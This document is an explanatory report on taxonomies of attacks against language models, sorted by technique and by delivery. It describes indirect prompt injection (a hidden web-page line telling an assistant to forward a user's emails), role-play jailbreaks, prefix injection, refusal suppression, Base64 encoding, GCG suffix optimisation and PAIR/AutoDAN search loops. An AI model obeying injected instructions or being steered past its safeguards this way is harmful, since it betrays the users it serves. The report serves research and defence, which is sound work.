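# Classifying attacks on language models by technique and by delivery

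## Attacks on language models and the ways of sorting them

A large language model (LLM) is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Chatbots, search assistants and coding tools run on such models. Developers try to prevent certain results, such as a model giving instructions for building a weapon or revealing a user's private messages to a stranger. An attack is an input designed to get one of those results anyway. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) counted 2,521 distinct attacks in a collection of 932 papers published since 2023. One can sort attacks by technique, meaning what they do to the model, or by delivery, meaning how the attacker produces them and gets them to the model. Many published lists combine the two.

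Two simple attacks show how widely attacks on language models vary. In one, a user asks a chatbot to play a character who answers every question, then asks the character for something the chatbot would normally refuse. In the other, a user asks an assistant to summarize a web page in which the author has placed an instruction for any AI assistant to forward the user's recent emails to an outside address. The instruction is in white text on a white background, so the user doesn't see it.

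### One stream of text

The web page attack works because a model receives instructions and data together as one sequence of tokens. The developer of an application writes a system prompt, a standing set of instructions that tells the model, for instance, to act as a concise financial assistant. The application combines this prompt with the user's input and any documents, web pages or tool results the task requires. Whoever controls some of that data can therefore write instructions into it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a reference taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces many of the security flaws in LLM applications to this mixing of instructions and data.

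Some people liken prompt injection to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls that comparison dangerous. David C points out that database programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterized queries, which ensure that the engine never executes what a user enters. A language model has no equivalent because it only predicts the next token. If a job applicant hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's scoring tool to approve the candidate, nothing in the model's construction marks that line as data rather than an instruction. David C therefore expects that developers may never fully fix the flaw and should limit the damage instead.

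Developers label the parts of the input with tags that show which text comes from the system and which from the user, and they train models to give the system's text priority, but this helps only partly. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, reports that models do not reliably use the tags to tell privileged text from untrusted text, and that the style of the text also influences them. In results that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes, removing the style of injected text but keeping its meaning reduced the average success rate of attacks in the paper's dataset from 61% to 10%, although a person would hardly notice the difference between the two versions.

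Developers' first defense against the role-play request is training. A model learns both useful and harmful abilities from its initial training on internet text. Developers then tune it on examples of good answers and reinforce the answers that human raters prefer (reinforcement learning from human feedback), which teaches it to refuse some requests. This training curbs harmful abilities but may not erase them, so an attacker may be able to recover them. Many providers also add filters, separate classifiers that check the user's input or the model's output and end the exchange if it looks harmful. Vassilev and colleagues consider filters a useful extra layer but warn that attackers can fool them too, and that a filter may fail on the same inputs as the model it protects.

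Neither measure fits the web page very well. The line is an attack because of who wrote it. Forwarding emails is an ordinary job for an email assistant, so a filter for dangerous content may not flag it.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

The role-play request is a jailbreak, an attack that gets a model to break its safety rules. The hidden line is a prompt injection, an attack that inserts the attacker's instructions into an application's input. The injection is indirect when those instructions arrive in a document, web page or tool result rather than in the user's message.

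People in the field use "prompt injection" and "jailbreaking" loosely. Willison, who named prompt injection in 2022, kept seeing one term used for the other, so he published a post titled "Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing" (Willison, 2024). The web page *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces his test, under which an attack is prompt injection only if someone has joined trusted text (the developer's prompt) to untrusted text. A role-play request typed straight into a model with no developer prompt is therefore only a jailbreak.

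Others distinguish jailbreaking from prompt injection differently. Willison (2024) complained that the then-current edition of NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, wrongly made jailbreaking a subset of prompt injection. The 2025 edition changed the wording, and its glossary defines a jailbreak as an attack by the system's primary user to get around restrictions on the model's output. Yet the same edition lists jailbreaking among the techniques of *indirect* prompt injection, where the attacker is by definition someone other than the user. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) allows jailbreaking to be either a subclass of prompt injection or a goal of it.

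The problem seems to be that the two terms describe different properties of an attack. "Jailbreak" refers to the rule that the attacker wants broken, while "prompt injection" refers to how the attacker's text comes to count as an instruction. If someone wrote the role-play request into the web page so that the assistant produced forbidden text while summarizing it, the attack would be both. A list that offers the two as alternatives has no suitable category for such an attack.

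### Threat models, access and success rates

Whether an attack matters depends on who can carry it out. A threat model is a description of the attacker's identity, goals, access, abilities and resources. For the role-play request, the attacker might be an ordinary user with an account and a free evening who wants one forbidden answer. For the web page, the attacker is the page's author, who controls only that page, cannot talk to the assistant and wants someone else's data. The victims also differ. Vassilev and colleagues note that many indirect injections harm the user whom the assistant is supposed to serve.

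Attacks can be sorted by how much access the attacker has to the system. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the model's weights, which are the numbers set by training. With the weights, the attacker can calculate how changing each token of the input would shift the output, and use this to search systematically for a harmful input. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals and can only send inputs and see the outputs. Gray-box attacks fall in between, such as when the attacker knows the model's architecture but not its weights. These categories can overlap, since Vassilev and colleagues describe strings of tokens that researchers found with white-box methods on openly published models and that then worked on closed commercial systems.

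A threat model should include an attacker's effort and persistence as well as their access. The *Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey* distinguishes a user who sends prompts and reads the outputs from an adversary who submits many queries and uses the replies to improve each one. Both could have the same access through the same website. The survey's defenses against the user include refusal training and output filtering, while those against the adversary include query throttling and randomized defenses.

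The usual measure of how well an attack works is the attack success rate (ASR), in its simplest form the share of attack goals that the attacker achieves. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak robustness, sets out the steps on which such a figure rests. The attacker starts from a harmful request *P* that the model would refuse and transforms it, for instance by wrapping it in a role-play. The model gives a response *R* to the transformed version. A judge, which may be a person or a program, then compares *R* with the original *P* and returns true or false: did the response fulfill the harmful intent? The judge does not see the transformed prompt, because the disguise may have changed the wording too much to compare. With *N* requests, one attempt at each,

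ASR = (number of requests for which the judge returns true) / *N*.

If 30 of 100 role-play requests get a harmful answer, the ASR is 30%. For the web page, the judge would instead check whether the emails were sent. The formula assumes one attempt per goal, so an attacker allowed fifty attempts will usually score higher with the same attack.

### What a good classification has to do

A taxonomy divides a body of knowledge into classes and states how they relate. In computer security, *A Critical Analysis of Vulnerability Taxonomies* (1996) calls for one that records past flaws in a form that helps designers anticipate new ones and defenders detect them. Shared names also matter. Iyer and colleagues found a single attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), under 29 different names in 376 papers. GCG uses a model's weights to search for a string of tokens that makes the model comply when added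 to a harmful request. A reader who took each name for a separate attack would badly overcount the attacks and struggle to compare results across papers.

*A Common Language for Computer Security Incidents* (Howard and Longstaff, 1998) lists six tests of a good taxonomy: its categories should be mutually exclusive, exhaustive, unambiguous, repeatable, accepted and useful. For this report, these reduce to four: categories should not overlap, they should cover everything, different people should get the same result when applying them, and that result should help someone make a decision.

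The categories in simple lists of attacks tend to overlap. Howard and Longstaff criticized a list of 24 attack terms that included both "virus" and "logic bomb" (code that lies dormant until some condition sets it off), even though a virus may contain a logic bomb. Real attackers also combine methods, so one attack can fall into several categories even when the terms are distinct. Sorting attacks by whether they corrupt information, leak it or deny service puts most of them in a single category, but Howard and Longstaff still thought it a poor scheme because it tells the reader so little.

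Iyer and colleagues measured how consistently attacks can be classified. Two people independently sorted 115 attacks into a grid whose rows are the attacker's targets and whose columns are techniques, and they chose the same cell for 86.1% of them. On the much finer list of 507 categories behind the grid, their agreement had a kappa of 0.70, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The team also had a second language model reclassify 200 attacks that a first had already classified. The two models agreed on the target in 94.5% of cases but on the exact cell in only 80.5%, and most of the disagreements were about technique. An attack's target therefore seems easier to recognize than its technique.

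A taxonomy can be a hierarchy or a set of axes. A hierarchy is a tree in which each item has exactly one place. In biology, for example, two animals of the same species always belong to the same genus, family, order, class, phylum and kingdom. An axis, which librarians call a facet, is an independent question asked about every item. *An Improved Method for Taxonomy Development* defines a taxonomy as a set of such axes, which it calls dimensions, and requires the answers within each dimension to be mutually exclusive and to cover every case. An attack can then have both a technique and a route without overlap, because these answer separate questions.

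The two running examples look like this on four axes:

| Question | Role-play request | Line in the web page |
|---|---|---|
| What does the text do to the model? | Gives it a character to play | Poses as an instruction to follow |
| What does the attacker want? | Forbidden content | The user's emails |
| By which channel does the text arrive? | The user's own message | A page that the assistant reads |
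| Who or what produced the text? | A person | A person |

Axes also need fewer labels than a tree. Five techniques, two channels and four kinds of producer make eleven labels and forty possible combinations. A tree with room for all forty must put one question at the top and repeat the others under every branch, so role-play, for example, appears under each kind of producer. But a scheme with axes can still be poor if its terms are vague. Howard and Longstaff judged an earlier three-dimensional taxonomy of software flaws to be mainly a sophisticated list. Several of its terms had no agreed definition, and the logical connection between its categories was weak.

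### One list or two

Under the heading "Attack Techniques", Vassilev and colleagues divide direct attacks into optimization-based attacks, manual methods and automated red teaming, in which one model writes attacks on another. All three categories describe how an attack is produced. The next level down describes what the attack does to the model, and role-play is listed there under manual methods. If an attacker's model wrote the same role-play request instead of a person, the attack would belong in a different category, even though the target model would receive identical text.

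Other schemes mix the questions differently. *JailMeter* (2026) lists manual, generation-based, implicit and multi-turn jailbreaks together, although these categories describe, respectively, an attack's author, the process that produced it, its disguise and the length of the conversation. *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) first separates attacks that manipulate individual tokens from attacks that work at the level of meaning, then divides only the latter by whether a human or a machine wrote them. *The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026) criticizes existing taxonomies for mostly capturing surface form or method of generation, and proposes sorting by a different criterion, the attacker's intent.

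Separating technique from delivery has a precedent. Howard and Longstaff observed in 1998 that authors who set out to list methods of attack often end up listing tools. Their scheme has one column for the tool (a typed command, a script, an autonomous program such as a virus) and another for the action the tool performs. Iyer and colleagues similarly treat the ways of generating attacks on language models as a category orthogonal to the attack types. They place GCG in their grid by the string it produces, not by the search that found it.

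A classification of attacks on language models can put technique (what the attack does) and delivery (how someone carries it out) in one list or two. A single list is shorter and matches the way researchers tend to publish, one named method at a time. Two lists are useful only if technique and delivery vary separately. If every role-play came from a person and every garbled string of tokens from a search program, one label would identify both, and a second list would add no information.

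## Technique: what an attack does to the model

A technique is what the content of an attack does to the model to get an unwanted result. An attack can give the model a character to play, pose as an instruction, put a request into a cipher, or surround a request with reasons to comply.

Technique is easily confused with four other properties of an attack. If the role-play request asks for a phishing email, the objective is to obtain forbidden content, and the harm category, the kind of damage the content could do, is fraud. The payload is the exact text that reaches the model. The search method, if the attacker used one, is the procedure that found this wording, such as a program that tried a thousand versions. All four can change while the technique remains role-play. The attacker can ask the same character for the system prompt, reword every sentence, or let a program do the writing. If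 the attacker instead drops the character and sends the original request in a cipher, the technique changes but the objective and harm category stay the same.

### What an analyst can see

HiddenLayer, an AI security company, built its taxonomy of adversarial prompts around the difference between technique and objective. *Introducing a Taxonomy of Adversarial Prompt Engineering* (Parker, Simpson and Lu, 2025) puts prompts, the strings that someone sends, in the bottom layer. Techniques are patterns that recur across prompts, such as refusal suppression, which forbids the words a model normally uses to refuse. Tactics are groups of similar techniques. For example, faking a tool call and faking an earlier conversation both belong to Context Manipulation. Objectives are separate from these layers because an analyst who finds a ban on the word "cannot" in a log usually can't tell what the sender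 wanted from it.

This use of "tactic" differs from the usual one in computer security. In MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalog of attackers' behavior, a tactic is often what the attacker wants at one stage, such as getting into a network or taking data out. Lu (2026) argues in *Updating HiddenLayer's APE Taxonomy* that defining tactics by the attacker's goal doesn't work for prompts, because the same visible behavior can serve many goals.

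HiddenLayer's first list of objectives mixed different kinds of entries. Lu writes that some of the nine described the attacker's intent, some the impact, some a class of failure and some a method of getting past controls. Evading a filter, for example, is usually a step toward something else, and "alignment bypass" may only be the condition that lets an attacker steal data or trigger a tool. An analyst who had to choose one label for such an attack would have been choosing between the means ("alignment bypass") and the end ("data leakage").

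The June 2026 revision replaced the list with a hierarchy. The top level has three categories of impact that security teams already use: loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. The level below contains the objectives, such as exposing the system prompt (confidentiality), unauthorized tool use (integrity) and running up the victim's bill (availability). Only one objective, content policy violation, has subtypes, which include phishing and self-harm. These subtypes are harm categories, and an attack that forwards someone's emails can be classified without one.

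Analysts can't always separate what they observe from what they infer as cleanly as the scheme suggests. The revision added pretexting, a technique that uses a fabricated scenario or justification to make a restricted request look legitimate. A sender may claim to be testing the company's filters, but the text doesn't show whether that is true, and a real tester could send the same words. Some entries also describe delivery. Lu lists "multi-turn crescendo" as a technique, although the number of turns is part of interaction shape. The name of another entry, "Algorithmic Attacks", seems to refer to how someone makes the text.

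### Two reasons why safety training fails

Sorting attacks by mechanism goes back largely to *Jailbroken*, in which Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two failure modes to explain why attacks work on safety-trained models.

The first is competing objectives in the model's training. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to be safe, and an attacker can write a prompt in which safety conflicts with the other two. In prefix injection, the prompt tells the model to begin its answer with a cheerful phrase of agreement. The instruction looks harmless, so the model follows it. Refusals rarely come after such a phrase in ordinary text, so the model's initial training then favors continuing the answer.

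The second is mismatched generalization. Initial training covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so the model has abilities that safety training didn't cover. For example, GPT-4 had learned to read Base64, which encodes text as letters, digits and symbols, but its safety training probably included few or no examples of refusing a request written that way.

Wei and colleagues tested these ideas by changing one part of an attack at a time, using 32 harmful requests drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing. With GPT-4, prefix injection worked on 22% of the requests, but on only 6% when the opening phrase was just "Hello!". Refusal suppression worked on 25%, and on none when the rules were inverted to encourage apologies. These results support the account of competing objectives, at least for GPT-4. Prefix injection never worked on Claude v1.3, so comparing it with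 the "Hello!" version provides no evidence about that model.

The Base64 results are harder to interpret. With GPT-4, the attack worked on 34% of requests when both the request and the answer were in Base64, 9% when only the request was encoded, and 6% when only the answer was. Wei and colleagues conclude that encoding the request matters more, but the difference between 9% and 6% is one request out of 32, and the order was reversed on Claude v1.3. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model, provides better evidence for mismatched generalization. Its replies to the Base64 attack were unclear 91% of the time, apparently because it couldn't read the encoding, so the weakness appeared only in models that could read it.

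The two failure modes explain why attacks work, but they don't divide attacks neatly. A demand for short words and a demand for an unusual output format both restrict the form of the answer, yet Wei and colleagues put the first under competing objectives, because a model's professionally written refusals don't fit that style, and the second under mismatched generalization. They also acknowledged that they could confirm their hypotheses only indirectly, because the companies kept the models' weights and training data private.

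Later researchers have kept the two classes and adjusted them. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) still sorts attacks this way, and *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) groups them by mechanism in a larger hierarchy. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) found a practical difference between the classes. Many mismatched-generalization attacks got much less useful answers than expected from the models' low refusal rates, probably because models write worse in ciphers and rare languages. If so, these attacks may become more dangerous as models improve.

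*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos et al., 2025) makes the largest revision. It adds a third cause, lack of robustness, and a fourth class for attacks that mix causes. A model lacks robustness when small changes to an input that wouldn't affect a person's answer greatly change the model's output. The paper attributes this to parts of the harmful domain with too few training examples. This makes lack of robustness hard to tell apart from mismatched generalization, which also comes from gaps in the safety data.

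### A meaningless suffix

The suffixes that GCG adds to harmful requests mean nothing to a person, so GCG is hard to classify under any definition of technique. Researchers who use Wei's classes disagree about which one it belongs to. Peláez-González and colleagues classify it as lack of robustness. *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (2025) defines competing-objectives attacks as those that search for a prompt to maximize the probability of harmful output, which would include GCG. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, seem to classify it as mismatched generalization.

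"Obfuscation" is a poor label for a GCG attack because the harmful request stays in plain words. "Lexical trigger" would suggest that particular words set off a learned response, but GCG finds a different string on nearly every run. "Optimized suffix" describes only how the string is found.

Experiments on models' internals give a better answer. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) studied how GCG suffixes affect the fixed marker tokens that a chat system inserts between the user's message and the model's reply. Information passes between tokens through attention, the part of the model that weighs how much each earlier token contributes to a later one. When the team blocked attention from the suffix to those markers in 1,000 successful attacks, mainly on the small model Gemma2-2B, the attacks consistently failed. Blocking attention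 from the suffix to other parts of the text only occasionally had this effect. In a second experiment, they copied the attention outputs at the markers from successful attacks into failed ones, which made most of the failed attacks succeed.

The researchers then measured how much of the information arriving at the last marker came from the suffix and how much from the request. GCG suffixes contributed over 1.5 times as much as any other kind of added text they tried, including hand-written demands for cooperation, while the harmful request's contribution almost disappeared. Suffixes that worked on more requests also tended to dominate more strongly, with a correlation of 0.55 at the most informative layer. When the researchers weakened the strongest 1% of the connections from the user's text to the markers, the attack success rate on Gemma2 fell from 60% to 9%, while scores on tests of general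 ability fell by about two points or less.

So the technique of a GCG suffix could be called something like "crowding out the request". I would be cautious about using that name for every meaningless suffix, since the experiments covered one family of attacks and models of at most 8 billion parameters. GCG suffixes also differ from hand-written attacks in degree, because Ben-Tov and colleagues found that some hand-written attacks dominate the markers strongly too. I would list a suffix that nobody has examined in this way as "unreadable suffix, effect unknown".

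### Fake examples and combined prompts

An attacker can also fill a long message with invented examples of an assistant answering harmful questions and put the real question at the end. Models can learn a task from examples in their input, which is called in-context learning, and these examples show a pattern of compliance for the model to continue. Peláez-González and colleagues report that a few examples can work even if they are on a different topic from the real question. This suggests that the model picks up the pattern of answering more than the content of the examples.

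The technique is demonstration by example whether the message contains five examples or five hundred, although the number may decide whether the attack works. The attack is still single-turn when the examples look like a conversation, because the attacker sends everything in one message. If the examples are presented as earlier turns that really took place, the prompt also fakes a conversation and so uses two techniques.

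Peláez-González and colleagues place these attacks under competing objectives, but within that class they sort them by whether someone builds the prompt by hand, from examples or automatically. They don't count attacks with examples as automatic, because a person has to supply the examples and a template, though they note that an attacker can have an unaligned language model generate the examples.

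Many prompts combine techniques more freely than this. According to Lu, real ones often mix obfuscation, faked context, emotional pressure and restrictions on the output. HiddenLayer's website now highlights which words of a sample prompt belong to which technique. The revision also removed "Attack Concatenation" as a separate technique. That seems right to me, because the label doesn't identify which techniques are combined. The "mixed" class of Peláez-González and colleagues has the same weakness. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) instead classifies each attack by its dominant mechanism, which keeps the count simple but leaves out the others.

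Combining techniques can make an attack succeed more often than any of them would alone. Wei and colleagues used prefix injection, refusal suppression and Base64 in one prompt, which worked on 56% of requests with GPT-4 and 66% with Claude v1.3. Alone, none of the three worked on more than 34% of requests with GPT-4 or 38% with Claude. The combination might do better simply because it gives the attacker three chances. If the techniques succeeded independently of one another, at least one of three separate attempts would work on about 61% of requests with GPT-4 and 48% with Claude. The techniques may therefore have reinforced each other on Claude, but having three chances is enough to explain the GPT-4 result. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) builds on a stronger hypothesis, that techniques a model resists one at a time can succeed together because the combination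 is further from anything in its safety training.

A classification can handle prompts that combine techniques by recording a separate yes or no for each one, such as whether the prompt assigns a character, encodes the request, or restricts the wording of the answer.

### How alike two prompts must be

Whether two prompts share a technique depends on how detailed the classification is. Wei and colleagues use two classes of attack, while the list behind Iyer and colleagues' grid has 507 categories. HiddenLayer requires any new technique from contributors to be a distinct approach rather than a minor change of wording, but its rule does not define "minor". In the 2026 revision, the company merged a technique about weakly covered languages into "Translated Language" and dropped "Zero-Shot Prompting" because it overlapped with ordinary prompting.

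A broad class can hide differences that matter to a defender. Base64 and ROT13, a cipher that shifts each letter by thirteen places, are both encodings. With GPT-4, Wei and colleagues got harmful answers to 34% of requests using Base64 and 16% using ROT13, and most of the other ROT13 replies were unclear. Mismatched generalization is an even broader class, which includes these encodings and also requests for an article in the style of a website known for fake news. A filter that decodes encoded text would not catch those requests.

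Very narrow categories have the opposite problem, since every rewording can pass for a new attack. In *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026) extracted a dictionary of basic skills from earlier jailbreaks and found that they could explain later, unseen attacks as combinations of a few of those skills. The explanations improved as the dictionary covered more skills. Many attacks published under new names may therefore contain no new technique. Whoever builds the dictionary still has to choose how finely to divide the skills.

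Researchers might find the right level of classification by looking inside the model and counting two prompts as the same technique if they work through the same internal process. Two groups have tried something similar and reached nearly opposite results.

Ball and colleagues compared a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it reads, on the same request with and without a given jailbreak. They averaged the differences to get a vector for each type of jailbreak. They then subtracted one type's vector from the activations while the model processed attacks of other types that had previously succeeded. In most cases, fewer than 5% of those attacks still worked, compared with 57% to 71% when they subtracted a random vector. Vectors from either of Wei's two classes also worked against attacks from the other, and the vector from GCG suffixes stopped every attack on the three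 models where they tried it. These results might suggest that all jailbreaks share one mechanism.

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts made with 35 attack methods. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to predict which attempts would succeed. The probes were right at least 70% of the time on methods included in their training data. Their accuracy was often worse than guessing on a method held out of training, except with a Mistral model without safety tuning. The researchers conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features of a prompt.

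The two results may be compatible. Ball and colleagues tested whether they could push a model back toward refusing, and many different attacks could end by weakening the same tendency to refuse. Kirch and colleagues tried to predict from the prompt whether an attack would succeed, and the attacks may still differ at that stage. The groups also used different models. Even in the study by Ball and colleagues, activations clustered by type of jailbreak, so the techniques can differ even if they all end by weakening refusal.

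### Text or effect

Newer work separates two of the effects an attack can have. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found one direction in a model's activations that tracks whether a request is harmful and another that tracks whether the model will refuse. When they pushed activations along the first direction, the model judged harmless requests to be harmful. Pushing them along the second made the model refuse without changing that judgment. Some jailbreaks reduced the refusal signal and left the harmfulness signal largely intact.

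Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, used the same two directions to compare three successful attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, and found a similar pattern on Qwen-2.5-7B:

| Attack | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| A persona that ignores all rules (DAN) | Stays high | Suppressed |
| A reworded request (PAIR) | Suppressed | Stays active |
| A request disguised as code (CodeAttack) | Suppressed | Suppressed |

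These are the signals while the model reads the prompt. For DAN and PAIR, both signals returned strongly once the model was writing the harmful answer, too late to stop it. The table suggests that at least some of the differences between techniques that are visible in the text correspond to differences inside the model, and that Wei's two classes are too coarse to describe them.

It is still more practical to define technique as the kind of move a reader can identify in an attack's text, and to record the internal effect separately where someone has measured it. Defining technique by internal effect would be a mistake because the effect depends on the model. The most successful role-play prompt that Wei and colleagues tested worked on 75% of requests with GPT-4 and on none with Claude v1.3, which refused even a harmless request in that form. If technique were defined by effect, the same prompt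 would have one technique on GPT-4 and a different one, or none, on Claude. An analyst would also need the model's weights to classify anything, so most attacks on commercial systems would go unclassified. A technique has to be named by its effect only in cases like the meaningless suffix, where a reader can't identify any move in the text.

The entry for PAIR shows why the record should describe the text of an attack rather than the procedure that produced it. Chua and colleagues label PAIR "semantic rewriting", but it is a procedure in which one language model repeatedly revises its attack on another. It could produce a reworded request on one run and a role-play on the next. Its row in the table describes the prompts that succeeded in this experiment, and prompts from another run might belong in the row for DAN.

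## Delivery: three different things called by one name

A procedure such as PAIR belongs under delivery rather than technique, but "delivery" is a loose word. It could mean that an attack came through a web page, over five messages or from a script.

"Delivery" can refer to three separate properties of an attack. *Route* is the channel by which the attack text reaches the model, either direct (the user's own input) or indirect (a document, web page or tool output). *Interaction shape* is whether the attack takes one message or several, and whether later messages depend on the model's replies. *Execution mode* is who or what produces the attempts: a person (manual), a fixed program (scripted), a search procedure (optimized) or an AI system that plans the attack itself (agentic).

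The role-play request is direct, takes one message and is manual. If the user writes a short program that sends it under fifty different character names, only the execution mode changes. If the user puts the same text in a file and has the chatbot read it, only the route changes.

### What "delivery method" leaves out

In *Breaking Agent Backbones*, Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues (2025) use "delivery" to mean only the route an attack takes. They study AI agents, systems in which a model works through a task in steps and can call tools. They sort each attack by its goal and its "delivery method", which is either direct or indirect.

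Attacks with that label can still differ in many ways, as their own data show. The team recruited 947 people for a game in which they produced 194,331 distinct attacks on ten simulated applications. After each attempt, players saw the application's response and a score from 0 to 100, which they could use to write the next attempt. The researchers resubmitted the successful attacks to seven models, kept 210 of the strongest, and had a program send these to 34 models, repeating each test five times. A player's direct attack is still direct when the program resends it, even though only the player could react to a low score.

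The label also leaves out the number of messages. Bazinska and colleagues suggest treating a longer attack as a chain of single calls to the model, so its length is recorded in the chain and not in the delivery method. This works for comparing models on a fixed set of attacks, which is their purpose. The label misleads only if a reader assumes that attacks with the same delivery method take the same effort or come from the same kind of attacker.

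### Messages and attempts

Interaction shape and execution mode are easy to confuse because both can involve a long series of messages. The shape depends on the conversation that the target model sees. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced PAIR, in which the attacking model keeps a full history of its earlier attempts but the target receives each new prompt with no memory of the last one. Each prompt is therefore a single-turn attack, even though a run may send up to 90 of them.

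An attack can also use several messages without adapting them to the model's replies. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) describes an earlier method, the Contextual Interaction Attack, that has a model write all the turns of a conversation in one go. Interaction shape therefore has three values: one message, a fixed series, and a series that depends on the replies.

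### A precedent from 1998

Howard and Longstaff put tools, actions and the vulnerabilities that tools exploit in separate columns. Their eight tools are physical attack, information exchange, user command, script or program, autonomous agent, toolkit, distributed tool and data tap.

Some of these correspond closely to execution modes, with a user command matching the manual mode and a script or program matching the scripted mode. An autonomous agent, such as a virus or worm, differs from an agentic attacker despite the similar name, because a worm in 1998 followed the code its author gave it, while an agentic attacker chooses its own techniques. Nothing on the list corresponds to the optimized mode, where a procedure scores its attempts and improves on them.

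The tool column also mixes modes with other things. Information exchange includes social engineering (tricking people into giving away information), which describes what the attacker does to the victim. A data tap is a device that picks up the radiation a computer gives off, so it is closer to a route. Toolkits are packages of other tools. Researchers therefore can't simply apply the list to language models.

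### Four execution modes

The modes differ in who does the work at each step of an attack:

| Mode | Who proposes an attempt | Feedback used | Who chooses the next attempt | Access and budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | A person | The reply, and any score on display | The person | An ordinary account; the person's time |
| Scripted | A fixed program, from templates or a stored list | None | Nobody: the order or rule is set in advance | Any means of sending text; cheap per attempt |
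| Optimized | An algorithm or an attacking model | A score for each attempt | A fixed search rule | From replies only to full weights; tens to hundreds of thousands of queries |
| Agentic | An AI system | Replies, scores, its own notes and experiments | The AI system | Usually queries to a target, plus tools and computing time |

A person working by hand needs the least access. Russinovich and colleagues tested their attack manually on public chatbots, with at most four attempts per task. If the model refused a question, they edited it and sent it again, or started a new chat where the website didn't allow editing. Manual testing is limited by how many people are available. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, needed an online competition with over 500 participants to test defenses this way, and note that large-scale human testing is expensive.

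Scripted attacks give up feedback to send more prompts. Chao and colleagues used ten popular jailbreak templates from a public website as a baseline for PAIR. A program can insert any list of requests into such templates and send the results in order, whatever the model replies. An attack is still scripted if a language model writes the prompts, as long as it writes each one independently of the others. Best-of-N sampling is also scripted, because it draws independent variations until one works.

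Templates are also easy to recognize. *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a weakness of attacks that rely on them, and mentions that some researchers then improve their templates by search. An attack is no longer scripted once the results of earlier attempts shape later ones.

### The search loop

In an optimized attack, a procedure proposes one or more candidate inputs, scores them, selects which to keep, and repeats until an attack succeeds or the budget runs out. Nasr and colleagues describe a four-step loop of this sort as the structure behind most adaptive attacks, and they count human red-teaming (attacking a system to test it) as one version of it. People also try something, look at the result and try again. An attack that uses such a loop is optimized only if a fixed procedure decides what to keep and what to try next.

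GCG is the standard example of gradient search. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, score a suffix by how likely it makes the model to begin its answer by agreeing. If *x* is the request with the suffix attached and *y* is the agreeing phrase, the score is the loss

*L*(*x*) = −log *p*(*y* | *x*),

where *p*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model answers *x* with *y*. A lower loss means that agreement is more likely. The rest of the answer doesn't enter the formula, because GCG relies on the same effect as prefix injection: a model that begins by agreeing usually continues.

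There are too many possible suffixes to test them all. If the vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, changing just one token in a 20-token suffix allows hundreds of thousands of replacements. GCG shortlists replacements for each position using the gradient, which estimates from the model's weights how each replacement would change the loss. It then picks a few hundred of these at random, runs the model on each to get the exact loss, keeps the one with the lowest loss and repeats the process from the new suffix. With the usual settings of 512 candidates per step and 500 steps, finding one suffix takes 256,000 runs of the model. To find a suffix that works on more requests and models, Zou and colleagues added up the losses across several of each, adding a new request whenever the suffix worked on all the earlier ones.

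Evolutionary search can use the same score as GCG and produce very different text. *AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) starts from a role-play prompt written by a person and has a language model reword it into a varied population. Each prompt's fitness score is GCG's loss with the sign reversed. The best prompts pass unchanged into the next generation. The others come from parents chosen at random, with higher-scoring prompts more likely to be chosen. The procedure swaps sentences between parents, has the language model reword some of the results, and replaces words with near-synonyms that have appeared in more successful prompts. It stops when the target's reply no longer contains typical refusal words or when it reaches its limit. The results are readable role-play prompts whose technique came from a person, and the search only improved the wording.

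PAIR uses an attacking model instead of a gradient or a population. This model receives the objective and writes a prompt, the target answers, and a judge decides whether the answer fulfills the objective. If it doesn't, the prompt, answer and verdict go back to the attacking model, which tries again. Chao and colleagues ran 30 such conversations side by side with at most three rounds each, which gives the limit of 90 queries. They set the technique outside the loop, in three versions of the attacking model's instructions, based on logical appeal, endorsement by an authority, and role-play. These versions could lead to very different attacks.

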